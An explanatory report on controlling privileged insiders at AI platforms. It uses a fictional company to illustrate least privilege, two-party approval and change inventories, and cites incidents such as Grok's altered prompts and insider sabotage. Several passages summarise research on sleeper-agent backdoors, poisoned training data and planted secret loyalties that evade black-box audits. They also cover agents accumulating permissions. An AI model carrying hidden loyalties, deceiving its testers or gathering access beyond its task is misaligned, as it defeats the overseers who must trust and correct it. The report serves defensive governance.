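# Governing privileged operators in AI platforms: separation of duties, visible changes and limited emergency powers

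## Privileged operators and the basic controls on them

An AI platform is a service through which people use an AI model, either directly, as with a public chatbot, or through other companies' software. A privileged operator is a person, team or AI agent whose access or authority allows changes to the platform that ordinary users and staff cannot make. (An AI agent is a program built around a model that plans and takes actions, such as editing files or running commands.) Platforms need privileged operators to repair faults, update the model and remove abusive customers, but the same power lets them alter the platform's behaviour without permission, hide mistakes or make exceptions for friends. Most of the controls against this misuse are older than AI. Businesses divided duties among their clerks long before computers existed, and computer scientists applied the idea to shared machines in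 the 1970s and 1980s.

### The parts of a platform

Training data are the text and other examples the model learns from. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, often billions of them, and they determine what the model does. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives the model before the user writes anything. It is usually a few paragraphs of ordinary language about tone, topics to avoid and facts about the company. Filters are separate programs that screen incoming requests and outgoing answers. Access rules determine who may use the platform and who may change each part of it. Logs record what users, staff and programs did.

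*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts prompts and retrieval databases (stores of documents from which software picks material to put before the model) as parts of an AI system alongside the weights, because they strongly affect what the system can do. Controls on operators should use this wider definition. An employee with no access to the weights may still be able to rewrite the prompt, and a user who reads the answers could not tell which of the two had changed.

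Access rules need particular care because they govern all the other parts. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way that an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X. Answering this requires checking whether O'Hara is on the list for file X, whether he can change the list, whether he can change who may change the list, and so on. Similarly, an administrator who can grant himself the right to edit the system prompt can in practice edit it, even if he does not yet have that right.

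### The operators

Engineers are the most obvious privileged operators because they train the model, release new versions and fix faults at night. Security staff have wide access to logs and accounts because they investigate everyone else. Policy teams decide what the model may discuss and which customers to suspend. Many of their members never touch the code, but they have power because engineers carry out their decisions. Executives have the same kind of power, and subordinates find it harder to refuse them. Cloud providers, which rent out computers, own the machines that store the weights and logs, and their administrators are not on the AI company's staff list.

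AI agents are the newest operators. Stix and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model working inside its own developer might have permission to read, write and execute on its own weights, its training or the mechanisms that oversee it, or on those of its successor. They called their account speculative because there was no public evidence about such permissions. By July 2026, leading developers were increasingly using AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors. An agent can then make changes in one job and, in another, run the checks meant to control them.

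The worked examples use a fictional company, Calder. It has one model, which it sells to business customers and also runs as a public chatbot that answers three million messages a day. Fifty people have production access, meaning they can reach the live service and not only a test copy. They are 34 engineers, 6 security staff, 7 members of the policy team and 3 executives. Calder rents its computers from a cloud provider, and a coding agent has write access to the shared file store that holds the system prompt.

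### What can go wrong, and why

An unauthorised change is a change to the platform made without approval from anyone entitled to give it. At Calder, an engineer might slip a line into the prompt that steers users towards a friend's shop. A concealed incident is a fault, breach or misuse that people hide from those who should be told. A security manager might discover the engineer's change and delete the log entries to spare the company embarrassment. Uneven application of rules means that operators treat like cases differently without a reason they could defend. The policy team might suspend a small customer for sending spam but let a large one carry on.

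Saltzer and Schroeder define "unauthorised" by the wishes of the person who controls the information, so under their definition nothing Calder's chief executive wants could be unauthorised. For the term to cover executives, authority has to come from a written rule that also binds them.

Any of these acts can come from malice, a well-meant shortcut or stolen credentials, such as passwords or digital keys. A malicious operator is an insider who uses legitimate access for a purpose that nobody authorised. An engineer who skips the review at two in the morning to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice has a proper purpose, but his change is just as unauthorised. When someone uses stolen credentials, the log records the actions under the employee's name, although she did not take them.

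In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) apply personnel security practice to AI. They classify human and AI insiders by how deliberately they act and how far an outsider directs them. Both criteria fit AI agents fairly well. Well-meaning developers may edit an agent's prompt bit by bit until the agent behaves in ways none of them intended, which Martin and Mercer call prompt-rot. An outsider may also plant text that the agent takes for an instruction, and can then use the agent's permissions much as they could use a stolen password.

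The cause matters because a control that works against one may not work against another. Requiring a physical security key at login stops most password thieves, but not an employee who misuses their own key. A warning screen helps a hurried engineer avoid a mistake but doesn't stop a malicious one. Vetting at the time of hiring is less useful against malicious insiders because, according to Martin and Mercer, most known human insiders turned after they had joined. They also call the evidence on insiders flimsy and suspect that the best ones are never discovered, so this pattern may not hold for unknown cases.

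### The basic controls

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when misuse is suspected. At Calder, perhaps six of the fifty need to edit the system prompt. Taking that right from the other 44 also prevents a thief from using their accounts to edit it.

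Least privilege weakens over time unless someone maintains it. Employees change jobs and keep their old permissions, which is known as privilege creep. Martin and Mercer warn that an AI agent could gather access in a similar way, for instance by persuading a manager that it cannot finish its work otherwise. Casper and Mindermann therefore want an agent's permissions to change with its task, unlike those of an ordinary account, which are granted once and kept. One of their examples is OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which by default has no network access and may edit only the files in its current workspace. They describe their findings on agents as exploratory, but count least privilege among the clearest points of agreement between the frameworks they compared.

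Stix and colleagues point out that limiting a powerful internal model to a few leaders reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but also the number who can notice a leader misusing it. Part of the solution is to treat reading and writing as separate permissions, a distinction already in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary. At Calder, all fifty people may read the prompt, but only six may edit it.

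The control for the remaining six is separation of duties, dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete and hide it alone. In one form, two-party control, a second person must approve an action before it takes effect. Saltzer and Schroeder called the underlying principle separation of privilege, and credited Roger Needham with seeing its relevance to computers in 1973. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because once different people or organisations hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. Their examples were the bank safe-deposit box and the firing of a nuclear weapon.

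Two-party control addresses accident, deception and breach of trust, which correspond fairly well to the shortcut, the stolen credential and malice. It is therefore more useful than a measure aimed at only one of these causes. However, it protects against only a single compromised person or credential, so two engineers who collude can get past it, as can a thief who has stolen both engineers' credentials.

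The idea reached commercial computing in fuller form in 1987, in a paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. Military computer security at the time was chiefly about keeping secrets. Clark and Wilson argued that a business usually cares more about keeping its data correct, and that this needs some mechanisms of its own. They held that even an authorised user should be unable to alter records in a way that loses or corrupts the company's assets. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprinted the paper, with responses from a workshop of 38 specialists, in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

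They took two mechanisms from bookkeeping. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which staff may change data only through fixed procedures that leave it consistent. A double-entry system, for example, records a payment in both accounts or in neither. The second is separation of duties, which divides the procedures among people. In a purchase, one employee requests the goods, another issues the order, another receives the delivery and another authorises payment, so an employee who invented a supplier would need accomplices.

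Katzke and Ruthberg include a nine-rule summary of the model, and several of the rules apply to an AI platform almost unchanged. Users may operate on trusted data only through approved programs, only a security officer may change permissions, and the system must log every operation. Separation of duties also implies that whoever programs a system should not also use it in production. Wilson suggested that the same division could govern a system's configuration, which would include a system prompt. For Calder, this would mean that nobody edits the live prompt by hand. An engineer would submit new text to a release program, which would hold it until a second engineer approved it. The program would then record the change and install the text. If any step failed, the old prompt would stay in place. Whoever maintains the release program would not be allowed to release prompts with it.

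The record in that procedure is a change record, which lists the change, its author, the time, the reason and the approver. Requiring a reason may deter abuse. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a "prescript", a rule people must follow before they get access, discourages abuse because it makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

Least privilege and two-party control prevent misuse by stopping an action before it takes effect, while a change record mostly helps detect misuse afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated detection with an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can easily get the papers but damages the cabinet, and the next legitimate user sees the damage. They doubted that this would work well in computers, where a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. An operator with write access to the logs can do the same.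 Detection also comes too late for irreversible harm. Prevention, however, slows everyone down, and in a crisis the delay may do more harm than the misuse would have, which is the argument for emergency powers.

### Why a bank ledger is easier to protect

*Commercial Security*, a short account of the Clark-Wilson model, points out that stock lists and ledgers have a physical counterpart, so a clerk can count the goods or the money and compare. A double-entry ledger can also be checked internally, because debits and credits must balance. The Clark-Wilson rules rely on both kinds of check, because data must agree with the real world and every procedure must take the data from one valid state to another. Somebody therefore has to be able to define "valid". Nobody can do that nearly as precisely for a chatbot's answers, which also have no physical counterpart to check them against.

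A small change to a system prompt also reaches much further than a false ledger entry, which might misstate a couple of accounts. Software puts the system prompt in front of every request, so if Calder's engineer adds a line at midnight and a colleague removes it at six, the line has gone into about 750,000 exchanges, assuming that messages arrive evenly through the day. Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who instructs the model always to act in that employee's own interest, and the prompt of xAI's Grok 3 reportedly once contained an instruction to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. But a prompt is text, so anyone with permission to read it can compare today's version with yesterday's and find the added line.

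Training leaves no such line. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, shifts a great many weights by small amounts and produces a file of numbers that no reviewer can read as instructions. A checksum, a short code computed from the file, would show that the weights had changed but not what the change does. Martin and Mercer hold that nobody can trace a model's specific outputs directly back to particular features of its software or hardware. They argue this from the nature of complex systems, not from measurements, and they note that researchers have begun to locate some representations inside models.

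The "sleeper agents" experiments they cite are harder to dismiss. Researchers trained language models to become covertly malicious on a certain date, and some of the deception survived further training meant to correct it. A tester who tried only earlier dates could easily have approved such a model.

Much of the control over weights therefore has to come before training, through limits on the data, the training program and who may start a run, because reviewers can at least read the data and the program. These controls work only if the company knows which models it has. Some organisations appear to let staff fine-tune their own variants, according to Stix and colleagues, and these are hard to track and may pass to colleagues who do not check them. A variant that a Calder engineer trained for one customer's demonstration could end up in public use, with no record of how it was trained.

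## List who can change what, and how each power could be misused

A company that has lost track of the models its staff have trained has probably lost track of other powers too. It can find them by making an inventory of powers, a table with one row for each part of the platform that someone could change. Each row records who can change that part, how fast the change takes effect, who would notice, and whether anyone could undo it. Some rows cover decisions and statements, such as suspending a customer or issuing a press statement, because an operator can use these to favour a friend or cover up a fault without changing the software.

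### Drawing up the inventory

Whoever compiles the inventory should take the names from the computers' permission settings and then test those settings, because announcements and organisation charts record only who is supposed to have access. In the summer of 2024, a technology company in Beijing told its staff three times to move their files to new servers, after which one department would lose its right to use the old ones. An engineer in that department, surnamed Wang, acknowledged the message, but his old password still worked in September, when he logged in to the old servers and deleted another department's files. An inventory based on the company's announcements would have left him out. According to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程師做內鬼 17小時清空公司AI遊戲89TB數據* (2026), maintenance staff noticed after 17 hours, by which time he had deleted 89 terabytes, including years of training material and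 several models. Prosecutors concluded that Wang wanted the space to run an acquaintance's models on his employer's machines. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal.

Indirect powers include changing access lists and controlling programs, since anyone who can instruct a program with write access effectively has that access too.

How fast a change takes effect matters mainly relative to how long it takes someone to notice it. A new line in Calder's prompt reaches users within seconds, while tampered training data may have no effect for months, which gives colleagues time to find it. The entry on undoing a change also needs care, because restoring an old setting does not recall answers that users have already acted on.

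A final column combines the others. One person can change something and hide it if every trace of the change is either under that person's control or of a kind that nobody examines. Calder has not yet introduced two-party control, and its inventory looks like this:

| Part | Who can change it | Time to take effect | Who would notice | Can Calder undo it? | Could one person change and hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
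| Training data | 10 engineers | Months, at the next full training run | Nobody, unless a colleague reads samples | Easily before training; afterwards only by retraining | Yes |
| Weights in service | 4 engineers; the cloud provider's administrators | Minutes | Nobody, unless someone compares checksums | Yes, from a saved copy | Yes |
| Later training (fine-tuning) | 12 engineers | Days | Testers, if the new behaviour turns up in their tests | Yes, by returning to the earlier version | Yes |
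| System prompt | 6 engineers on the list; all 34 through the coding agent | Seconds | Any of the fifty who reads it; users, if answers turn odd | Yes, in a minute | The author, yes; the change itself, not for long |
| Filters | 5 engineers, 2 policy staff | Minutes | Users, if a filter blocks too much | Yes | Yes, if the change loosens the filter |
| Customer-specific settings | 7 policy staff | At once | Perhaps the customer concerned | Yes | Yes |
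| Customer suspensions | 7 policy staff | At once | The suspended customer | Yes, unless the customer has left | Yes, if staff spare someone |
| Staff permissions | 3 security staff | At once | Nobody, unless someone reviews the list | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | 6 security staff; the cloud provider's administrators | At once | Nobody, without a second copy | No | Yes |
| Public statements | 3 executives | At once | Staff who know the facts | Only by a correction | Not if others worked on the incident |

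Several rows fail only because nobody checks. Calder could cheaply fix the row for weights by regularly comparing the file in service with the approved one, as *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the research institute IAPS, recommends. The report adds that this check does not work during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed file to compare them with.

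More people can change the system prompt than Calder's managers expected. They listed six editors, but any of the 34 engineers can ask the coding agent to change the prompt, because the agent can write to the file store that holds it. The log would then show the agent as the editor, not the engineer who gave it the task. Removing the agent's write access to the prompt's folder would take 28 people off the list of those who can change it.

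Leniency is much easier to hide than severity. Customers will complain if the policy team suspends them unfairly, but those it spares have every reason to keep quiet, as do users who benefit from a loosened filter. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether staff apply the rules evenly.

Calder should also sort the table by person, because some dangerous combinations of powers don't appear in any single row. Three of the six security staff who can delete log entries can also grant permissions. Each of them could grant themselves permission to edit the prompt, change it, remove the permission and delete the record. On paper, these three have more unchecked power over the model than the chief executive does, although an executive might be able to order one of them to use it.

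### Grok in 2025

Three failures of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, are real examples of the entries in such a table. In February 2025 users noticed a new line in Grok's publicly readable system prompt that told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and attributed it to an employee who thought it would help and had not asked anyone for confirmation. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk had no part in the change, and that the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out.

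One employee was apparently able to change a public chatbot's instructions without any colleague's agreement, in a way that shielded the company's owner from criticism. By Babuschkin's account, this was a well-meant shortcut, and he thought the episode showed the system working as it should. That is fair only for detection, since outsiders found the line by reading it.

The second failure began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, when someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In a statement the next day, reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its existing code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it goes live. The company promised to publish its prompts, add checks to stop employees skipping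 review, and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock. It had also reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

xAI did not disclose who made the change, what exactly the new text said or how it got past the review. Grok itself told a user that "some rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence about its maker's staff. The promise of new checks on employees suggests that xAI suspected one. An outsider with a stolen password would also fit the published facts, as would an employee acting on a superior's orders.

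The February and May statements are hard to reconcile. If xAI already had a review process in February, someone had bypassed it twice by mid-May; if it introduced the process afterwards, someone bypassed it within three months. xAI also announced in May that it would start publishing Grok's prompts, although Babuschkin had described them in February as open. Perhaps the bot on X had a separate prompt that users could not read. If so, an inventory needs a separate system prompt row for each product.

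By xAI's account, the July failure had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that on 7 July, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, an update to code upstream of the bot brought back old instructions. These changed how Grok interpreted users' posts. The bot praised Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that xAI said the bot had been drawing on X users' posts that contained extremist views. The update was live for 16 hours, which would have been two million exchanges at Calder's volume of traffic.

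Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, noted that xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The published and the forgotten instructions could have acted together, but outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. xAI's explanation, as Engadget quotes it, concerns a code path and does not identify who wrote or approved the update.

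Nothing in that explanation points to misuse, so what happened in July should not count as an operator abusing a power. But it does expose a gap that an abuser could use. Software assembles the instructions a model receives, sometimes from several places, so a reviewer who reads only the prompt file may see and approve only some of them. The code that assembles the instructions should therefore have its own row.

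Almost all public information about the causes of these failures comes from xAI, which had an interest in how the failures were perceived. This is why Calder's table includes public statements.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok, alleged that its intern Tian Keyu, a doctoral student, tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. Unlike Grok's misbehavior, the alleged tampering would not have been visible to users. ByteDance dismissed him in August. The company told a court that he had disrupted a research project but no official ones, according to TechNode (2024).

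Fortune (2024) reported that the affair became public in October through posts on Chinese social media, and that ByteDance then confirmed it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with training. The company's lawsuit, which became public in November, demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and an apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that Chinese companies often sue employees, but rarely interns and rarely for so much.

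The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his wages, according to UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, a Taiwanese report that draws on Bloomberg. The payment is one sixteenth of what ByteDance had claimed. Tian maintains that he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers.

Even by his own account, Tian stopped a colleague's work to settle a dispute about resources. The finding of breach does not establish whether that account is true or he committed deliberate sabotage, but the difference hardly matters for the inventory because the same access would have allowed either. It matters more that he was an intern. He was also the first author of a paper written with ByteDance staff that won a best-paper award in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Companies give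 promising juniors real access, and an inventory limited to senior or permanent staff would omit them.

### What an insider could build into a model

Tian's alleged tampering disrupted training. An operator with similar access might instead try to produce a model that works well but serves the wrong person. Banerjee and Aarne treat both as attacks on integrity, meaning a system's freedom from secret or unauthorised modification. Sabotage makes a model less capable or efficient, and ordinary performance tests should reveal it fairly easily. Subversion gives the model behaviour that advances the attacker's interests, and they divide it into ideological bias, backdoors and secret loyalties.

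Ideological bias is a consistent slant, for instance towards a government's view of events. It affects answers everywhere, so testers can find it by asking the model many politically sensitive questions, although they may disagree about what counts as neutral. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, like the date in the sleeper-agent experiments. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve the interests of whoever put it into the model.

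Outsiders can plant material on public web pages in the hope that a developer will collect it for training, but they can't control whether it gets through the developer's filters. The data for later training are mostly private, so tampering with them usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think that insiders would be more likely to succeed with these data because they can study the filters, and that companies probably vet the data less strictly. If they are right, Calder should worry more about the 12 engineers who can fine-tune the model than about the 10 who handle its original training data. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and attacks by states as the most likely, but they base these ratings on judgement, not a count of incidents.

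Their one example of a successful attack outside the laboratory is also weaker evidence than it seems. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator gave the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a backdoor by planting text in public code repositories, but their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote. Even if the report is accurate, it shows what an outsider can do with public data, since no privileged operator was involved.

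Laboratory evidence for backdoors is much stronger. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models of widely different sizes, up to 13 billion weights. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, spent several years researching ways to find them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes partial success. Statistical checks on the weights worked much better on small models than on large ones. A slower method, which works backwards from the model to the trigger, did better, but according to the report, detecting backdoors in today's large language models is still an unsolved problem. The researchers also could not be certain of removing a backdoor completely once they had found it.

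Reese and colleagues also found that models can acquire similar weaknesses without any attacker, by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. If Calder's testers find an odd trigger in the model, they therefore can't assume an engineer planted it. They need records of the data and of each training run to tell whether the trigger was deliberate or accidental.

#### How far the evidence on secret loyalties goes

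Whether secret loyalties already exist depends partly on the definition. Banerjee and Aarne's most serious category includes only models that scheme on someone's behalf in a wide range of situations, without needing a trigger. They wrote in 2026 that current models lacked the intelligence and awareness for this but might acquire them in the near future. Their claim about current models needs regular checking as models improve.

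A position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, uses a broader definition of secret loyalty. It includes any model whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The paper mentions a deployed model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is troubling in a public product but weak evidence of a plot. Someone may have trained the model to do this, or the model may have inferred whose opinions its maker would want it to follow.

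Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested an intermediate case by training three versions of the open model Qwen-2.5-Instruct, the largest with 32 billion weights, to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of those that substituted a different politician.

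They then acted as auditors who could question the models but not look inside them. Five standard techniques detected nothing when the auditors did not know whom the model served, even if they knew what triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, no technique succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts on any of these three models. Without the name, an automated auditing program also could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals. When the auditors knew both the name and the trigger, some unaltered models also gave answers that looked loyal, so a positive result was hard to interpret.

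Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning samples of the data were, and it picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. This supports assigning someone at Calder to examine fine-tuning data before each run. But the planted examples encouraged political violence, and a mild preference for one supplier's products would probably be harder to spot. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Draganov and colleagues in which a language model missed planted examples even with full details of how the attack worked.

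Researchers have shown that someone with access to later training can give a model a narrow hidden loyalty, and that questioning the finished model is a poor way to find it. None of the incidents described above involved an insider planting such a loyalty in a product. A model that makes its own plans to serve whoever it is loyal to is still only a prediction.

### What a short list of cases can prove

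A sceptic could point out that public cases are few and most were crude. Users read the February instruction in plain text, and xAI had investigated the May change and published an explanation by the next day. Wang's deletion came to light within a day. None of these cases resembles an insider patiently and secretly manipulating a model, and a company that spent heavily on preventing that might neglect careless changes, which certainly happen.

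The reply is that these cases are public because they were crude, which fits Martin and Mercer's suspicion about undiscovered insiders. Companies also have little reason to announce what they find internally. The ByteDance case offers some support. By the company's account, the tampering began in June. ByteDance knew about it and had already dismissed someone over it, but confirmed the dismissal only in October, after others had spread the story.

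The public record shows that careless and crude changes get through at real companies, which is enough to justify an inventory. It does not show how common subtle changes are. Subtle changes may be missing from the record because they are kept secret or because there are none. If their absence were treated as evidence of hidden misuse, no observation could count against that theory.

A company can do better than either side by measuring how often it notices changes. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad examples among training data to see whether the filters catch them, and Calder could similarly plant harmless changes in prompts, settings and permissions. Suppose staff notice a quarter of these. If operators made eight real unauthorised changes in a year, each as likely to escape notice as the planted ones, the chance that staff would miss all eight is 0.75⁸, or about one in ten.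 A year without a detected incident would then be fairly good evidence against eight or more such changes, but very weak evidence against one or two. The test would also overstate Calder's ability to catch a malicious operator, who would try harder to avoid notice than a colleague running a test.

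## Divide each change between people, and check that the second approval works

Most rows of Calder's inventory end in "yes" because one person can devise a change, deploy it to the live service and then erase the records of it. The usual remedy is to require a second person's approval. Its effectiveness depends on who may approve the change and what they review before approving it.

### One change in five steps

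Suppose Ruiz, an engineer at Calder, wants the chatbot to stop recommending a medicine that a regulator has withdrawn. She proposes new text for the system prompt and gives her reason. A reviewer reads the whole prompt, assembled as the model will receive it, and tries it on a test copy of the chatbot. An approver decides whether Calder should make the change. If the approver agrees, the release program deploys the text. A verifier then compares the live prompt with the approved one and reads a sample of the chatbot's answers.

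Reviewing and approving are different jobs. The reviewer needs the technical knowledge to judge whether the change does what Ruiz claims. The approver judges whether the company wants the change. If it affects medical advice, the approver may need to come from the policy team. One person can do both jobs for a routine change, because they are still checking someone else's work. The company should forbid combinations of roles that let people check their own work or choose who checks it.

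| Role | Task | Must not also be |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Writes the change and the reason | Reviewer, approver or verifier of the same change |
| Reviewer, approver | Test the change and decide on it | Proposer or verifier of the same change |
| Maintainer of the release program | Keeps the program that installs approved text | Anyone who proposes or approves what it installs |
| Verifier | Compares the live version with the approved one | Proposer, reviewer or approver of the same change |
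| Permissions administrator | Decides who may hold the other roles | Anyone who holds one of them |
| Log keeper | Keeps the record of every step | Any of the above |

Each approval must apply to one exact text. Otherwise Ruiz could get a harmless version approved and replace it before release. The release program can prevent this by computing a checksum of the text at the moment of approval and installing only text with the same checksum. Even moving a comma then requires a new approval, which irritates people but means nobody has to decide which edits are too small to matter.

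The log keeper has to be outside the chain because the verifier relies on the log to know what the approver approved. If Ruiz kept the log, she could enter an approval that nobody gave and install her text, and the verifier would find that the text matched the log. If the approver kept it, he could erase his approval once the change caused trouble. Calder can start by taking log access away from the three security staff who also grant permissions, but it still needs a log that the remaining keepers cannot alter without being noticed.

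### Dividing the roles in a small team

Under fixed separation, each person holds one role permanently. Three of Calder's six prompt editors would only propose changes, and the other three would only approve them. Software can enforce this by checking a list, but it uses people inefficiently. When all three approvers are asleep, the three proposers cannot approve one another's changes.

Per-transaction separation lets any of the six propose or approve, as long as nobody does both for the same change. The software has to record who did what on each change, but every proposal has five possible approvers. The weakness is that roles rotate, so two engineers may start approving each other's work uncritically, without ever agreeing to, because each will soon need the other's goodwill. Someone can also split a harmful change in two. Ruiz might propose a line telling the model to prefer suppliers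 on a certain list. A month later, she could ask an unsuspecting colleague to submit an edit adding her friend's shop to the list, then approve it herself. She would never have approved her own proposal, but she would have initiated both halves of the change. Calder would have to treat the prompt and the list as one item to catch this.

For its most sensitive changes, a company can require approval from any m people in a named group of n. Raising m means a dishonest proposer must deceive or recruit more people. Adding people to the group makes it easier to get enough approvals when some are unavailable. If each approver is reachable 90 per cent of the time, two particular people are both reachable only 81 per cent of the time, while at least two of three are reachable 97 per cent of the time. But a larger group also gives a dishonest proposer more people to approach.

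### Anthropic's two-party control

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been describing its version of this practice publicly since July 2023. In *Frontier Model Security* (2023), it recommended that nobody have standing access to critical production systems. Employees would ask a coworker for temporary access each time and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models, and thought even young companies could manage it.

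The fullest account is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), which covers more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a justification and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. The approver can judge the justification, and an investigator can check it later. Expiry leaves fewer active permissions to monitor. Anthropic claims only that the arrangement makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

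Separate rules govern changes to the repositories (shared stores of code) that hold weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, and designated teams own the critical parts. Every commit (a saved set of edits) must carry a cryptographic signature, which identifies the key that signed it but doesn't show whether the key's owner used it or whether the edit is a good idea. These rules protect weights and the systems around them, so a company like Calder would have to extend them to system prompts and customer settings itself.

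Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, so its controls had exceptions and bypasses in May 2025. The company did not say how many. The number matters because a review process can't stop a change that bypasses it. xAI also had a review process that month, and whoever changed Grok's prompt went around it.

#### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

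The May 2025 standard put "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. Anthropic uses this term for people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of their skill. Basic insiders have no permanent or temporary access to those systems. At Calder, all four engineers who can replace the weights would be sophisticated insiders, and the cloud provider's administrators might be too.

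Everyone entitled to file a request is by definition a sophisticated insider, so the standard does not require two-party control to stop any of them, though the control may well stop some. Anthropic did commit to resisting an outsider, or an employee without access, who got hold of a requester's account.

Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the month in which it activated the standard. Earlier versions of its framework for managing catastrophic risks had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the list of past changes in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risks would arise when large numbers of people got hold of an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft by one of a few employees. For the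 risks of automated AI research, it argued that the danger was sabotage by AI systems and generally not stolen weights. Both arguments are about theft, so they don't address an employee who changes the weights without stealing them.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still placed sophisticated insiders out of scope, now because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Nine months earlier, the stated reason had been that such protection was unnecessary. The company had also expanded its controls so that a second employee had to approve requests for "other sensitive resources" as well as weights, and holders of privileged cloud accounts had to log in again every hour.

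Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept both the two-party approval and the exclusion, and said that no frontier model developer, itself included, currently met the higher bar. The company listed ten security controls and redacted its caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval carries a caveat.

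In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not do much more to cause a catastrophe. This explicitly covers unauthorised changes to models. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Anthropic itself plans to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. It also says in a progress update that it has listed the controls that extreme security would need and begun to put them into production.

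Approval also protects only the route it covers. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. They took no weights, so they did not trigger the control on weights.

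Other developers have published less about the approval step. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) said that access to storage holding sensitive weights needed approval from several parties. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) included a security level at which staff outside the core research team could not access raw weights on their own authority, but presented it as an option for future models. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) would restrict the most dangerous models to a small number of experts, which applies least privilege but does not specify what any one of them could do alone. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) aimed to prevent theft by a motivated attacker without state backing.

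### What a second approver is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of Calder's fifty people with production access has a 0.1 per cent chance in any year of turning malicious and attempting a harmful change. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and without a second approval every attempt succeeds.

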